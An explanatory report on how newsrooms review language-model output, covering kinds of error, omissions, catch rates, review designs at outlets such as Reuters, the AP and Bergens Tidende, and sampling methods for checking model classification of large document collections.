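# Human review of language-model output in journalism: how it is done, what it costs and where it fails

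## What human review of language-model output involves

In human review of language-model output, often called human-in-the-loop review, a person examines what a model has produced and can change or reject it before anyone uses or publishes it. In journalism, the reviewer may be a reporter, editor, fact-checker or researcher. Newsrooms rely on this review because models produce false statements in the same confident prose as true ones, and because a newsroom is responsible for what it publishes, regardless of which tool wrote it.

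A large language model is a program that uses patterns in a very large body of text to calculate which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. It builds an answer by repeating that calculation, often hundreds of times. Developers train the model further to follow instructions, and many products can also search the web or read documents that the user supplies. But the model still generates text by the same calculation, and a wrong date can fit a sentence as well as the right one. Such errors are usually called hallucinations. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, define hallucination as fluent, coherent output that is factually incorrect or unfaithful to its source. A reviewer therefore has to stop false statements and also statements that the source doesn't support, even if they happen to be true.

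A small test from 31 October 2026 shows how much a model's answers depend on the material it has to work from. Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, asked three systems with web access about a German factory's groundwater permit, which the investigative outlet CORRECTIV had reported on. GPT-6 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 said they could not find the figures. Gemini 3 answered that the permit ran until 2040 and allowed 450,000 cubic metres a year, whereas the article gives 2042 and 1.3 million. The wrong answer looked no different from a right one. When the researchers supplied the link, all three systems answered correctly. The test used only one question, so it does not show how often such errors occur.

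### Bulk analysis and drafts

Journalists give models two jobs that call for different kinds of review. One is bulk analysis, in which a model sorts many documents or posts into categories or extracts facts from them. Suppose a reporter obtains 30,000 emails between a city and the company that runs its school buses, and has a model flag every email about a bus that never came. Readers will see the reporter's conclusions but not the labels they are based on.

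A draft is text that a model writes for publication, including summaries and headlines. In the same invented city, the auditor publishes a twelve-page report on the bus contract, and the reporter has a model turn it into a 150-word news item. The output itself goes to readers, and a reviewer can compare every sentence with the report. A reviewer of a bulk analysis has to work from a selection, since the reason for using a model was that nobody would read all 30,000 emails.

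### The kinds of error

Suppose the auditors reported that they checked 60 of the 212 invoices the bus company sent in 2025 and that nine had no signed route log. The company disputes three of the nine, and the auditors found no evidence of fraud. A model's output about this report can go wrong in at least six ways.

| Kind of error | In the model's output | In the source material |
|---|---|---|
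| Invented fact or quote | The auditor calls the findings "appalling" | The auditor used no such word |
| Wrong number or date | Nine of 212 invoices had no log | Nine of the 60 that the auditors checked |
| Wrong attribution | The auditors dispute three of the nine cases | The company disputes them |
| Unsupported interpretation | The company overcharged the city | Logs are missing; the auditors drew no such conclusion |
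| Omission | No mention of fraud either way | The auditors found no evidence of fraud |
| Item missed in a search | An email about a missing bus carries no flag | The email describes a bus that never came |

Invented material and wrong figures do reach print. Russell and colleagues used Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a model wrote a text, to classify articles that American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. They then checked 100 articles labelled as AI-generated and 100 labelled as human-written, and found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. Fabricated quotes, incorrect statistics and misdated events were typical. These errors had survived whatever checking the newspapers did, which in some cases was probably very little, since one newspaper in the wider sample, the *Argonaut*, consisted entirely of generated articles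 under the names of invented reporters. Established papers have also printed invented material. The Columbia Journalism Review's guide *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) mentions a *Wisconsin State Journal* reporter who lost her job after her story about a local development included a business, an owner and a quote that an AI tool had made up.

Wrong attribution and unsupported interpretation are harder to spot, because most of the words come from the source. One of the 16 media professionals whom Yu and colleagues interviewed, a producer at a German public broadcaster, gave the example of shops that "opened" again after some event. If the wording changes to "could open", listeners start to wonder what had threatened the shops. Another interviewee had seen AI merge separate statements into one. A third found that a promising source was an obscure outlet reposting somebody else's work,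 so a reporter who trusted the citation would have credited the wrong people.

### Why an omission is harder to see than a false statement

Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than false statements because the draft contains nothing to look up. A reviewer can check "nine of 212" against the auditor's report and find that the second number is wrong. To notice that the line about fraud is missing, the reviewer has to read the report first, decide which points a fair account needs, and then look for them in the draft. A reviewer who only checks each sentence of the draft against the report can approve an item in which every sentence is correct but which leaves readers suspecting fraud.

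Yu and colleagues measured how much information is lost when language models rewrite news articles. They had four models (GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3-32B) write short versions of 12 published articles from Germany, Australia and China for five audiences, such as young people on social media or specialists in the subject. Each model did this twice, once with a plain instruction and once with an instruction to change only the form and keep the facts, attributions and degree of certainty, which produced 480 versions in total. Beforehand, a researcher and a journalist had chosen two to four pieces of information in each article that a reader needed to understand it.

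No omission changed the main idea of a story, but the models kept on average only 71 to 80% of the essential pieces of information, depending on the model. The stricter instruction added just 3 to 9 percentage points. When DeepSeek rewrote a report about turning vacant buildings into affordable housing, the version for young readers left out that safety requirements would stay in force, while the version for people with limited command of the language included it.

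These percentages are somewhat uncertain. Two people decided what was essential, and an automated classifier did the counting. It agreed with human judgement in 91% of the 103 cases the researchers checked, but they had also used those cases to choose its settings. The length limit of 120 to 180 words, in English and German, also forced the models to leave something out. Still, two to four points fit into 150 words. A reviewer who asked only whether the draft got the story right would have passed all 480 versions.

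Searches can produce omissions on a larger scale. If the model flags 400 of the 30,000 emails, a reporter who opens all 400 will find every email flagged by mistake but none of the relevant ones the model missed.

### From source to correction

The bus audit illustrates the whole process. The reporter downloads the auditor's report and keeps a copy, because the reviewer will need the same document the model received. The model generates the 150-word draft. The reviewer, in this case a second reporter, reads the report and then the draft, changes "nine of 212" to "nine of the 60 that auditors checked", deletes the quote and restores the sentence about fraud. An editor then gives sign-off, the recorded decision of a responsible person that the item may run. Sign-off is separate from review, even when one person does both, because it means taking responsibility for publishing the text as well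 as identifying what is wrong with it.

The item goes online. The next morning, the bus company writes to say that the invoices date from 2025, not 2024 as the item states. The newsroom checks the saved report, confirms the error, corrects the year and tells readers about the change. The newsroom also learns that its review process failed to stop an error, since the wrong year was in the draft and the reviewer passed it.

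Reviewing the emails takes more steps. The reporter opens the 400 flagged messages, throws out 90 that concern something else, and writes that at least 310 emails describe buses that never came. The reporter says "at least" because the review confirmed 310 cases but did not show how many the model missed.

### How review fails

Reviewers never see some items. Nobody opened the 29,600 unflagged emails, for example. Staff may also use tools that the newsroom does not know about. A journalist at a public broadcaster told Yu and colleagues that she uses her own AI assistant at work because the official one does not cover all her needs. Newsrooms also release some output without review by design. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), which newsrooms can adapt, commits journalists to try to verify generated material but exempts output such as chatbot answers, for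 which it relies on safeguards and regular monitoring instead. Individual review becomes impossible if a newsroom adapts each story to each reader, as a manager at a German broadcaster remarked when imagining a thousand versions of one report.

A reviewer may not have the source. Without the auditor's report, the second reporter could judge only whether the draft sounded plausible, and models are good at producing plausible text. The same problem arises when the model could not open the source either. Yu and colleagues gave the three systems links to a Facebook post and a WeChat article. In five of six attempts, the system reported that it could not open the page. In the sixth, Gemini 3 gave an account anyway, without a citation, and a reviewer would have had nothing to check it against.

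Journalists themselves complain of a lack of time. "With my pay and resources I can only verify so far," a journalist at a state-affiliated Chinese news organisation told Yu and colleagues. Ramaa Sharma spoke to 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics for the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, and the leaders told her much the same. The Indian news site Scroll has limited how much AI-assisted output its staff have to review, after close checking began to wear them out.

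Finally, a reviewer who has the item, the source and enough time can still miss an error. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence gives reason to question it. The Reuters Institute article describes three studies by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School, with 1,372 participants in all. People adopted AI answers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, and still became more confident. Experienced editors may not do this as readily, but Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is responsible for AI policy at Czech Television, told Sharma that it is easy to leave the cited sources unopened.

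A remedy for one of these failures may do nothing for another. More time does not help a reviewer who has no source, and a better reviewer cannot find an error in an email that stays in the unflagged pile.

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of errors they find in the output they review. If 50 drafts contain 40 errors and the reviewer finds 30, the catch rate is 75% and ten errors are published. If a better model made only 20 errors, the same catch rate would let five through, so the number of published errors depends on the model as well as the reviewer. The catch rate can't be calculated from the number of corrections alone, because a reviewer who made 30 corrections may have found 30 errors out of 40, or 30 out of 120, which would be a catch rate of 25%. Someone has to know the total, for instance by planting known errors and removing them before publication.

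### How common AI use and the promise of review are

Most newsrooms now use AI somewhere, but few let it work autonomously. *Future Newsrooms Study 2026* (Lambertini, MacLeod and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 448 newsrooms in 86 countries in March and April 2026. It found that 78% used AI for transcription and translation, and typically between 21% and 40% used it for other tasks. For transcription, 10% used it fully autonomously, and 4% or less did so for any other task. Most respondents were editors and executives, who may not know everything their staff do.

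Surveys of journalists also show wide use. Cision, a company that serves the public-relations trade, surveyed nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets, and only 21% said they used no AI tools, down from 33% a year earlier (Abramo, 2026, *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches*). The most recent broadly representative survey, the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, found that drafting was much rarer than other uses. Of the 1,004 journalists surveyed in late 2024, 56% used AI at least weekly, but only 10% used it for first drafts at least monthly. Russell and colleagues found that Pangram labelled 9.1% of some 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 as wholly or partly AI-generated. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones, which tend to have fewer people to check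 articles.

Almost all newsrooms with written rules on AI promise human review. *Local Differences, Global Lessons* (2025) compares the policies of ten news organisations, all of which require human oversight before anyone uses or publishes generated content. According to *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026), De-Lima-Santos and colleagues looked at guidelines from 17 countries and found that almost all of them strongly required human supervision. Bloomberg's head of editorial standards told CJR that nothing gets published without human oversight, and the *Toronto Star* promises in its standards guide, quoted by J-Source, that a journalist reviews every piece. In the European Union, human review can also exempt a text from the legal duty to disclose that AI generated it.

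Many journalists work without such rules, or without knowing of them. In the British survey, 44% said their main outlet had guidelines on human oversight. Patterson (2026), in *What newsroom leaders say matters most in AI adoption*, cites an HEC Montréal study of more than 400 journalists in which 36% did not know whether their organisation had an AI policy. The Montréal researchers' own summary, Obvia's *Generative AI and the Journalism Profession*, reports that individual journalists, especially young ones, have driven adoption more than their employers have, which helps explain these findings.

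*Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism*, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation's (CNTI) review of 30 research papers, concludes that newsrooms with AI policies prioritize human supervision and verification, but that few of the policies explain how to do either or set up a clear mechanism for oversight. Claudia Báez, a consultant who works with Latin American newsrooms, says in the review that such policies rarely become part of the daily workflow. She cites the Colombian newspaper *El Espectador*, where AI-generated misinformation went unnoticed for months.

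## Deciding what is reviewed, by whom and when

A newsroom that promises human review has to decide which items to check, who checks them and when. It can also forbid some uses of language models outright, so that those uses need no review. These choices affect one another. A reporter who covered a story can check a summary of it faster than an editor who has to learn the facts first, so a newsroom that uses reporters as reviewers can check more items.

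### Uses that newsrooms forbid

A ban makes most sense where a reviewer would have nothing to compare the output with. A generated photograph of a flood has no original, unlike a generated summary, which an editor can check against the article. The news agency Reuters does not use AI to make images or video for its journalism, according to *From call centres to newsroom tools* (2025), an article from WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers. Other bans have little to do with accuracy. The *AI Policy* of The A.V. Club, an American entertainment site, forbids all editorial text written by generative AI because the site wants its writers' own voice, which fact-checking can't add to a generated review.

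A ban can also cover only some of a newspaper's writers. Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026) reports that the *New York Times* bars freelancers from drafting, editing or rephrasing copy with AI, while its staff have approved tools and separate rules. That is reasonable, since a newspaper sees little of how freelancers work. But the ban would not have prevented the AI-fabricated quote that the paper was criticized for that same month, because its own Canada bureau chief wrote the article.

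A newsroom that bans a tool loses any time it would have saved, and the ban only works if journalists obey it. If a journalist secretly uses the tool, reviewers won't know to check the text with special care. Limiting what a tool does is sometimes better than banning it. The *Brainerd Dispatch* in Minnesota helped develop a program that writes short news stories from police blotters, which are logs of incidents and arrests. The Journalist's Resource's *AI in the newsroom* explains that the program leaves out names, race and ethnicity to avoid exposing people who have been arrested but not convicted. Leaving out names also removes the risk that a tired reviewer will miss a wrong one.

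Bans also tend to loosen. In 2023 the Associated Press (AP) told its journalists not to use ChatGPT for publishable content and to treat any output from a generative tool as unvetted source material. In practice, this means a reporter may follow up a model's statement but can't cite it as confirmation. A year later, AP's *Updates to generative AI standards* allowed experiments with translations, summaries and headlines, all based on an AP journalist's story and edited by another journalist where necessary. The agency revised its rules again in July 2026. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), which relays a report by the site Digwatch, also lists early research, document summaries and transcription among the permitted uses. AI still may not replace original reporting, source verification, fact-checking or editorial judgement, and a journalist must review every output.

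*The Guardian* has moved in the same direction but added a check before the model is used. Until March 2026 it ruled out generative AI for text or images meant for direct publication, except in special circumstances. *As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths* (Bucy, 2026) reports that staff may now use it for tasks such as analysing parliamentary documents or suggesting image descriptions, under human oversight and with a senior editor's explicit permission. Requiring permission lets an editor stop an unsuitable use early, but the newsroom also needs to review the output to find mistakes.

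### Every item or a sample

Bucy writes that the BBC runs no AI-assisted story until a journalist has approved it. The argument for this rule is that reviewers can only stop errors in items they read.

Checking a small random sample of a model's summaries would let most of the faulty ones through. *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes the work of *Bergens Tidende*, a Norwegian regional daily that, along with its owner, Schibsted Media, funds Trattner's research centre. The paper's reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day, and a model writes a short version of each. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, guesses that one short version in ten needs a fix. At 20 stories a day, that is ten faulty summaries in five days. An editor who checked two randomly chosen summaries a day would come across one of the ten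 on average, and the other nine would run.

The argument against checking everything is that reviewers get tired and may then approve items after barely reading them. One answer is to limit the reviewing load, as the Indian site Scroll has done for its staff. Scroll keeps the promise to check everything by limiting the amount of AI-assisted work, and so gives up part of the tool's benefit.

Samples can also reveal patterns that a reviewer checking one text at a time could miss. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, told the Reuters Institute that nobody can tell from one translated text whether a model uses male pronouns too often, but that the pattern shows up across 10,000 texts. Even newsrooms that check every draft therefore have a reason to review a large batch now and then.

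### The reporter, an editor or both

At *Bergens Tidende*, a reporter writes the story, because the paper does not currently let AI write stories, and a model then summarizes it. The reporter checks the summary and is responsible for it, and an editor checks it again before it runs. Vold estimates that the reporter's check takes less time than writing the summary by hand. Trattner attributes this to the reporter already knowing what a correct summary would contain. The fixes Vold describes fit this explanation. They mostly correct clumsy grammar or add what the reporter considers the main point, and the person who wrote the story can see at once when that point is missing.

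Thomson Reuters, the parent company of the Reuters news agency, built a tool that wrote synopses for editors and expected it to save time. In *From lab to newsroom* (Gupta, 2025), a research manager who was asked about work with the company's legal editors said that junior editors did get faster. Senior editors took longer than before because they examined the model's choices and reread the original text. The manager gave no error counts, so it is unclear whether the extra work improved the synopses. But the junior editors may have been faster partly because they checked less. A newsroom that judges its reviewers by speed could end up rewarding the ones who skip the source.

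Still, a reporter has weaknesses as a reviewer. If the reporter got a date wrong in the story, the summary will repeat it, and the reporter will think it is right. Reporters also fill gaps without noticing. One who sat through the meeting may not see that "The council rejected the plan" will puzzle a reader who has never heard of a plan. An editor is more likely to notice, because an editor reads more like that reader. But editors are often the busiest people in the building. Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible for AI at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, told the Reuters Institute that middle managers there were "super packed" even before anyone asked them to look after AI.

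Using both reviewers should catch more errors, though probably fewer than their separate catch rates would imply. If reporters catch 75% of errors and editors catch 60%, then of 40 errors, ten would get past the reporters and four would get past both. This assumes that editors find the remaining ten at their usual rate. They may well do worse, since the reporters have already caught the easy ones, and each reviewer may relax because they believe the other will look closely. Giving them separate jobs helps. The reporter can check facts and quotes against the notes, and the editor can look for what a reader would misunderstand or miss.

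Two people also check each draft at Cleveland.com and the *Plain Dealer* in Ohio, where the model does much more of the writing. CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) describes the "AI rewrite desk", which started in January 2026. A reporter collects the facts and quotes and gives them to Joshua Newman, the rewrite specialist, who uses an in-house version of ChatGPT to turn them into an article. Newman and the reporter then both verify the article, including the quotes, which they have found the model is most likely to get wrong.

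The reporter has to check the draft too, because Newman can only compare it with the material that came in. Only the reporter knows what the farmer said at the kitchen table and whether the notes recorded it properly. For some items, however, the reporter has only forwarded a press release or a meeting transcript. These articles carry a byline shared with "Advance Local Express Desk", named after the paper's parent company. In those cases the reporter may know no more about the subject than Newman does, so a second check adds less unless one of them reads the whole document.

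### Why an absence of known errors is weak evidence

Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, told CJR in February 2026 that errors do appear in the drafts but none had been published. The desk had then been working for only about six weeks. The larger problem is that a newsroom learns of a published error only when somebody notices and reports it. The two people best placed to notice have already read the article and approved it. Readers don't have the reporter's notes, someone slightly misquoted may not complain, and hardly anyone outside the newsroom can spot an omission.

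Suppose the desk had published ten errors, each with a one-in-ten chance of leading to a complaint. The probability of receiving no complaints would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so hearing nothing would not be unusual. The hallucinated claims that Russell and colleagues found in American newspapers were discovered because outsiders went back and checked.

Better evidence would come from having someone who had not worked on the articles compare a random selection of them with the original material. Even if that person found no errors in *n* articles, the true share of faulty articles could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% level of confidence, or about 3% for 100 articles.

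*Bergens Tidende* similarly says that, as far as it knows, it has never published a critical mistake in a summary. This is slightly better evidence, because readers can compare a summary with the full story, but "critical" leaves out smaller mistakes. Vold also says that hallucinations almost never occur in the summaries, whereas Johanna Johansson of Schibsted Media called hallucinations "surprisingly common" in AI-generated content in general. Trattner suggests that a narrow task may produce fewer errors, and that a reporter who knows the story may spot the remaining ones faster. Reviewers may also have missed some errors, and Vold's estimate can only include those that somebody noticed.

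### After each machine step or only at the end

Many tools run several machine steps in a row, and an error in the first can carry through to the rest. KSAT, a San Antonio television station, took part in an AP programme that helped local newsrooms adopt AI, where it worked on automatic transcripts and summaries of live events such as press conferences. According to an AP case study quoted by The Journalist's Resource, the team concluded that no AI transcript was perfect and that a person would have to step in between the transcription and the summary. A journalist therefore corrects the transcript before a model summarises it.

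Suppose the police chief says that officers made fifteen arrests, but the transcript says "fifty". The model repeats "fifty" in its summary, and a reviewer who compares the summary with the transcript sees that they match and approves the item. Someone has to check the recording to find the error, and KSAT's arrangement has a person do this at the transcription stage, where the error arises.

A single check at the end can save time, because correcting an hour of transcript can easily take more than an hour, while a short summary may contain only five or six facts, each of which a reviewer can find in the recording. This works well for false statements but less well for omissions, because the program may have garbled the chief's most important sentence so badly that the model left it out, and the reviewer would have no reason to look for it. An end check against the recording is probably enough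 when the reviewer attended the press conference. If nobody from the newsroom did, someone should check the transcript separately, at least the passages that matter. Transcription has improved since the project ran in 2023, so a newsroom should test its current program before adding the extra step.

Nadja Schaetz and Anna Schjøtt, two researchers who observed the AP programme, found that participating newsrooms questioned whether the tools would free up resources when people still had to oversee them.

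An early check is most useful when the next step produces several versions of the text. Under AP's procedure for Spanish translations, an AP journalist writes the story, a model translates it, and a member of the Spanish-language staff edits the translation. Reuters can follow the first paragraph of a breaking story with half a dozen translations within moments, its editor-in-chief, Alessandra Galloni, said in a lecture excerpted in *How Reuters is using AI to help its reporting* (Roush, 2026). If a journalist misses a wrong figure in that paragraph, the error can appear in seven languages, and a translator who compares a translation with the English text won't find it, because the two match.

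### What a person can check in six seconds

Reuters sells financial news to traders, who may act on a headline the moment it appears, so it sends some of these headlines, called alerts, without anyone seeing them first. In an account published by Talking Biz News in 2024 or earlier, Reuters said that it released more than 1,000 pieces of economic data a month without human intervention and had sent alerts on company results automatically for about 15 years. According to The Baron's *Inside the 'cybernetic newsroom'*, some headlines have to go out within a second, which no person can manage.

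Skipping human review is easier to defend when the data arrive in a fixed format. If an unemployment rate always appears in the same field of the same table, developers can test the program on years of past releases, and a reviewer with one second to check the result would add nothing. The Puerto Rican newspaper *El Vocero* developed a similar tool in the AP programme, which turns updates from the US National Hurricane Center into publishable weather alerts, where a delay can also do harm. The argument is weaker for company results, for which Reuters said it used a mixture of AI and older language-processing methods. Interpreting a company's wording leaves more room for error than copying a number from a table.

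A journalist sees the alerts that Reuters produces with Fact Genie, a tool that reads press releases and suggests headlines. The tool now also drafts some "urgents", the first paragraphs of a breaking story. Galloni said in March 2026 that nothing of this kind goes out until a person has checked that it is correct (Roush, 2026, *How Reuters is using artificial intelligence*).

The journalist may have very little time to check the tool's suggestions. Chris Peters, who works on the agency's fast news desks, told Gupta that Fact Genie scans a document in under five seconds, that journalists then review and cross-check its suggestions, and that the first alert often goes out within six seconds. If the scan takes nearly five seconds and the alert goes out at six, the journalist has little more than one second. These figures are rough, and a colleague in the same conversation said that generating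 alerts takes ten seconds. *Balancing Automation and Accuracy* (Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) gives publication times of six to eight seconds, taken from public documents and industry reports. None of these figures measures how long the journalist spends on the check.

Most people need two or three seconds to read a ten-word headline. A journalist can gain some time by opening the press release while the model is still working, and knowing the company helps. The software may also help. According to ZenML, a technology site that summarised an interview about the tool, the program highlights the matching passage in the press release when a journalist clicks to approve an alert. If the alert reads "Company cuts profit forecast to $1.2 billion", the journalist can confirm in a few seconds that the highlighted sentence contains "profit forecast" and "1.2 billion". The journalist does not have time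 to find out whether the chief executive's departure is announced on page two, or whether the press release is fake.

The journalist also sees only what earlier steps let through. A manager who worked on the tool told Gupta that there are about 100,000 releases a day, and that AI filters out those without news value before the language model receives them. If the filter drops an important release, the journalist gets no alert to review.

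Reuters has some safeguards around this brief check. It first gave Fact Genie to ten senior journalists and expanded its use once they had shown safe, reliable results. Bucy points out that traders quickly notice and react to wrong information. That helps the agency correct an error, but by then a customer may have traded on it. The simplest safeguard would be to give journalists a few more seconds to check each alert. Reuters says it aims to publish important alerts within 30 seconds of receiving a release, so a journalist could study an alert for 15 seconds and still meet that goal. But competitors may be faster, and some customers pay to get the news those 15 seconds sooner.

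The agency's promise is easier to believe for slower products. Its technology chief, Ramachandran, writes in *The tools that keep Reuters journalists* that the summary and translation tools produce starting points, which journalists edit, verify and take responsibility for. The article describes Super Summaries, which has extended earnings coverage to more than 3,600 additional companies, only as scale "applied with editorial judgment". Anyone assessing that product would need to know who reads each summary, and when.

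### Matching the design to the output

The likely harm is the main reason to check every item or to forbid a use. How easy an item is to check depends largely on who has the source, which also suggests who should review it. The deadline limits how much the reviewer can check. If it leaves too little time for a check that the likely harm makes necessary, the newsroom has to publish later or openly accept the risk. The designs below are based on the cases above. They are starting points, because items of the same type can differ in likely harm, and a summary of a court case can do far more damage than a summary of a football match.

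| Output | Likely harm of an error | How easy it is to check | Deadline | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a finished story | Low to moderate | Easy, with the story at hand | Minutes | The reporter checks every summary, then an editor reads it |
| Article drafted from a reporter's notes | High, especially for quotes and accusations | Hard for anyone except the reporter | Hours | The reporter checks it against notes and recordings; an editor looks for gaps and unclear passages |
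| Item based on a press release or official report | Moderate | Easy for someone who reads the whole document | Hours | One reviewer reads the document before the draft; a second joins if the item accuses anyone |
| Summary of a recorded event | Moderate to high | Slow, because the reviewer has to listen | Hours | A person corrects the transcript first, or checks the summary against the recording |
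| Translation | Moderate | Possible only for someone who reads both languages | Minutes to hours | An editor approves the original; a bilingual editor then checks the translation |
| Alert from a press release | High, because traders act at once | Easy for one figure, hard for omissions | Seconds | A specialist compares the alert with the source passage; a fuller check follows before the longer story |
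| Alert from data in a fixed format | High | Easy to test in advance | About a second | No check of single alerts; thorough testing beforehand, and a person on duty to correct errors |
| Labels on thousands of documents | Depends on the conclusion drawn | Easy for one document, impossible for all | Days or weeks | Reviewers check every document the story cites, and random samples of both flagged and unflagged documents |
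| Realistic image of a news event | High | Impossible, since no original exists | Any | Ban |

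## Checking a model's analysis of a large document collection

Reviewers can check a model's sorting of thousands of documents by reading every item it flagged, or by labeling a random sample of the whole collection themselves and comparing their labels with the model's. The choice depends on what the story will claim. A reporter only has to be sure of 310 emails to write that at least 310 describe buses that never came, but a claim that 6% of someone's posts are about race also requires knowing how many such posts the model missed.

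### Checking every flagged item

In 2023 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and *The Salt Lake Tribune* investigated sexual misconduct by mental health workers in Utah. The state's licensing agency puts its disciplinary records online, but they cover violations of every kind and include more than 3,200 filings, according to one ProPublica article in the series. ProPublica later explained that the reporters gave a model some confirmed cases and a set of keywords, and had it pick out the documents related to sexual misconduct. Two reporters then reviewed each result and used licensing records to confirm that it belonged in that category. The agency had disciplined nearly 200 mental health professionals since 2012, more than a third of them for sexual misconduct, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah knows it has a ‘safety problem’ with mental health workers* (2023).

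People confirmed every case, so the model's false alarms could not inflate that figure. Missed cases could only make it too low, so "more than a third" is a minimum. Even a better model or a third reviewer could not have found some cases by reading the documents. For example, one therapist's public disciplinary records mentioned touching, but the reporters had to learn from former patients that the accusations were sexual.

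ProPublica used a model in February 2025 for a story about science grants. Aides to Senator Ted Cruz had searched the descriptions of federal grants for 699 terms, such as "women" and "diversify", and published a list of projects that they said promoted diversity programmes or neo-Marxist ideas. The Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Investigation Reveals How Biden-Harris Diverted Billions from Scientific Research* gives the total as 3,483. The aides had not read them all. ProPublica told a model to read every description as an investigative journalist looking for such themes would, and not to guess. The reporters were especially interested in the grants in which the model found no such themes. They read the researchers' full summaries of those grants and many others, including every grant they described in the story. A $470,000 project on how mint plants evolved had apparently been listed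 because its application used "diversify" about the plants and "female" about a young scientist on the team.

This check was enough for the story, which reported "numerous examples" of unrelated projects but didn't estimate their share of the list. The model may well have read a political theme into other harmless projects, and the reporters would have missed any of those they didn't read, but the published examples would still be true. Estimating the share would have required a random sample. The blog Astral Codex Ten drew one from the same database and gave the result in its headline, *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science*. That figure depends on one reader's idea of what counts as woke, but it is an estimate for the whole list.

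A much larger project covers police records in California. After a 2018 law opened files on shootings, serious uses of force and some kinds of misconduct, journalists and their partners requested them from nearly 700 agencies. In August 2025 they published a database of about 1.5 million pages. Models extract dates and other facts and classify the cases by type. The team manually reviews every case that machine learning flags as misconduct, according to *How AI-assisted workflows are unlocking California police records*, an article in Current by staff of the public broadcaster KQED. People also supervised the grouping of documents into cases, according to *How LLMs Made the Police Records Access Project Possible* by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which worked on the database.

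HRDAG's *Pulling Back the Curtain on LLMs & Policing Data* (2025) explains that the group prioritized precision over recall because it considered wrong output a serious problem. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the category, and recall is the share of items in the category that the model flags. Prompting the model to flag only clear cases usually raises precision and lowers recall, because the model skips borderline cases.

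Favoring precision over recall makes sense for a date or case type that goes into a database unchecked. Where people review every flagged item, I expect favoring recall to work better.

A false alarm takes a reviewer a minute or two to dismiss, but nobody sees an item that the model failed to flag. The prompt should therefore tell the model to flag items liberally, up to the point where reviewers see so many false alarms that they start approving items without checking them. A newsroom can test for this by planting known errors among the flagged items.

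### Looking for what the model missed

In the bus example, 310 of the 400 flagged emails were relevant, a precision of 78%. Suppose the reporter then opens 300 of the 29,600 unflagged emails at random and finds three about missing buses. That rate of 1% suggests the model missed about 296 relevant emails, nearly as many as it found. Recall would be 310 out of 606, or 51%. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only three emails. The 95% range runs from about 60 missed emails to about 860, so recall could be between 27% and 84%. Even so, the reporter now knows that "at least 310" may be far below the real number.

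If none of the 300 emails is relevant, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the share of relevant emails in the pile. When a share *p* of the pile is relevant, the chance of drawing *n* emails with no relevant ones among them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 irrelevant emails, the reporter can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of the pile is relevant. But 1% of 29,600 is again 296 emails. To bring the limit down to 30, the reporter would have to read about 3,000 emails and find none that are relevant.

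Random sampling is a slow way to find rare items, so it helps to look where the model is likely to have missed some. The reporter can search the unflagged emails for "no-show" or "still waiting", or run the model again with a looser prompt and read the additional emails it flags. Relevant emails found this way raise the confirmed count, but they can't show how many remain because the reporter did not choose them at random.

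Reporters can also find gaps by comparing the results with a list that somebody else compiled. The California team checks its cases against the deaths, uses of force and complaints that agencies report to the state's Department of Justice, and has found thousands of additional cases this way. Those cases were missing because agencies had not sent the files, but the same kind of comparison can also reveal items that a model overlooked. The bus reporter could use the school district's log of complaints from parents. An incident that appears on neither list will still go unnoticed.

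### The Washington Post's evaluation set

In April 2026 *The Washington Post* reported that Elon Musk had posted about race on X almost every day for months. The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint, *Elon Musk’s online posts show him increasingly focused on race and whiteness* (2026), includes the Post's method note. The Post used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to classify 65,918 posts from January 2023 to mid-April 2026. The model received the text of each post, any text in its images and, where relevant, the post that Musk was answering. It labelled about 850 posts from the last seven months of that period, or 6%, as being about race, nearly triple the rate of the previous two years. Journalists checked 400 posts by hand and measured the model's accuracy, the share of posts it labelled correctly, at 93%.

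The journalist who did the analysis explains the reasoning in IRE's *Using LLMs in Data Journalism Can Be Trustworthy*, published by the association Investigative Reporters and Editors. Readers trust a newsroom to do a good job if it reads every post, so a newsroom that lets a model do the reading has to prove that the model comes to about the same conclusions. To do this, people label a random subset, ideally a few hundred items, and compare. The article recommends that the published method note disclose five things:

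1. the underlying dataset
2. the model
3. the definition of the category
4. the size of the evaluation set
5. the accuracy on that set, and the accuracy of the numbers in the story if later fixes by hand made it different

The model got 372 of the 400 posts right, an accuracy of 93%. The 95% margin of error for a random sample is 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 / 400), or about 2.5 percentage points, so accuracy on the full collection is probably between 90.5% and 95.5%. A random sample of 400 would give almost the same margin for ten million posts as for 65,918, but halving the margin would take four times as many labels.

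### How a share can be wrong when accuracy is high

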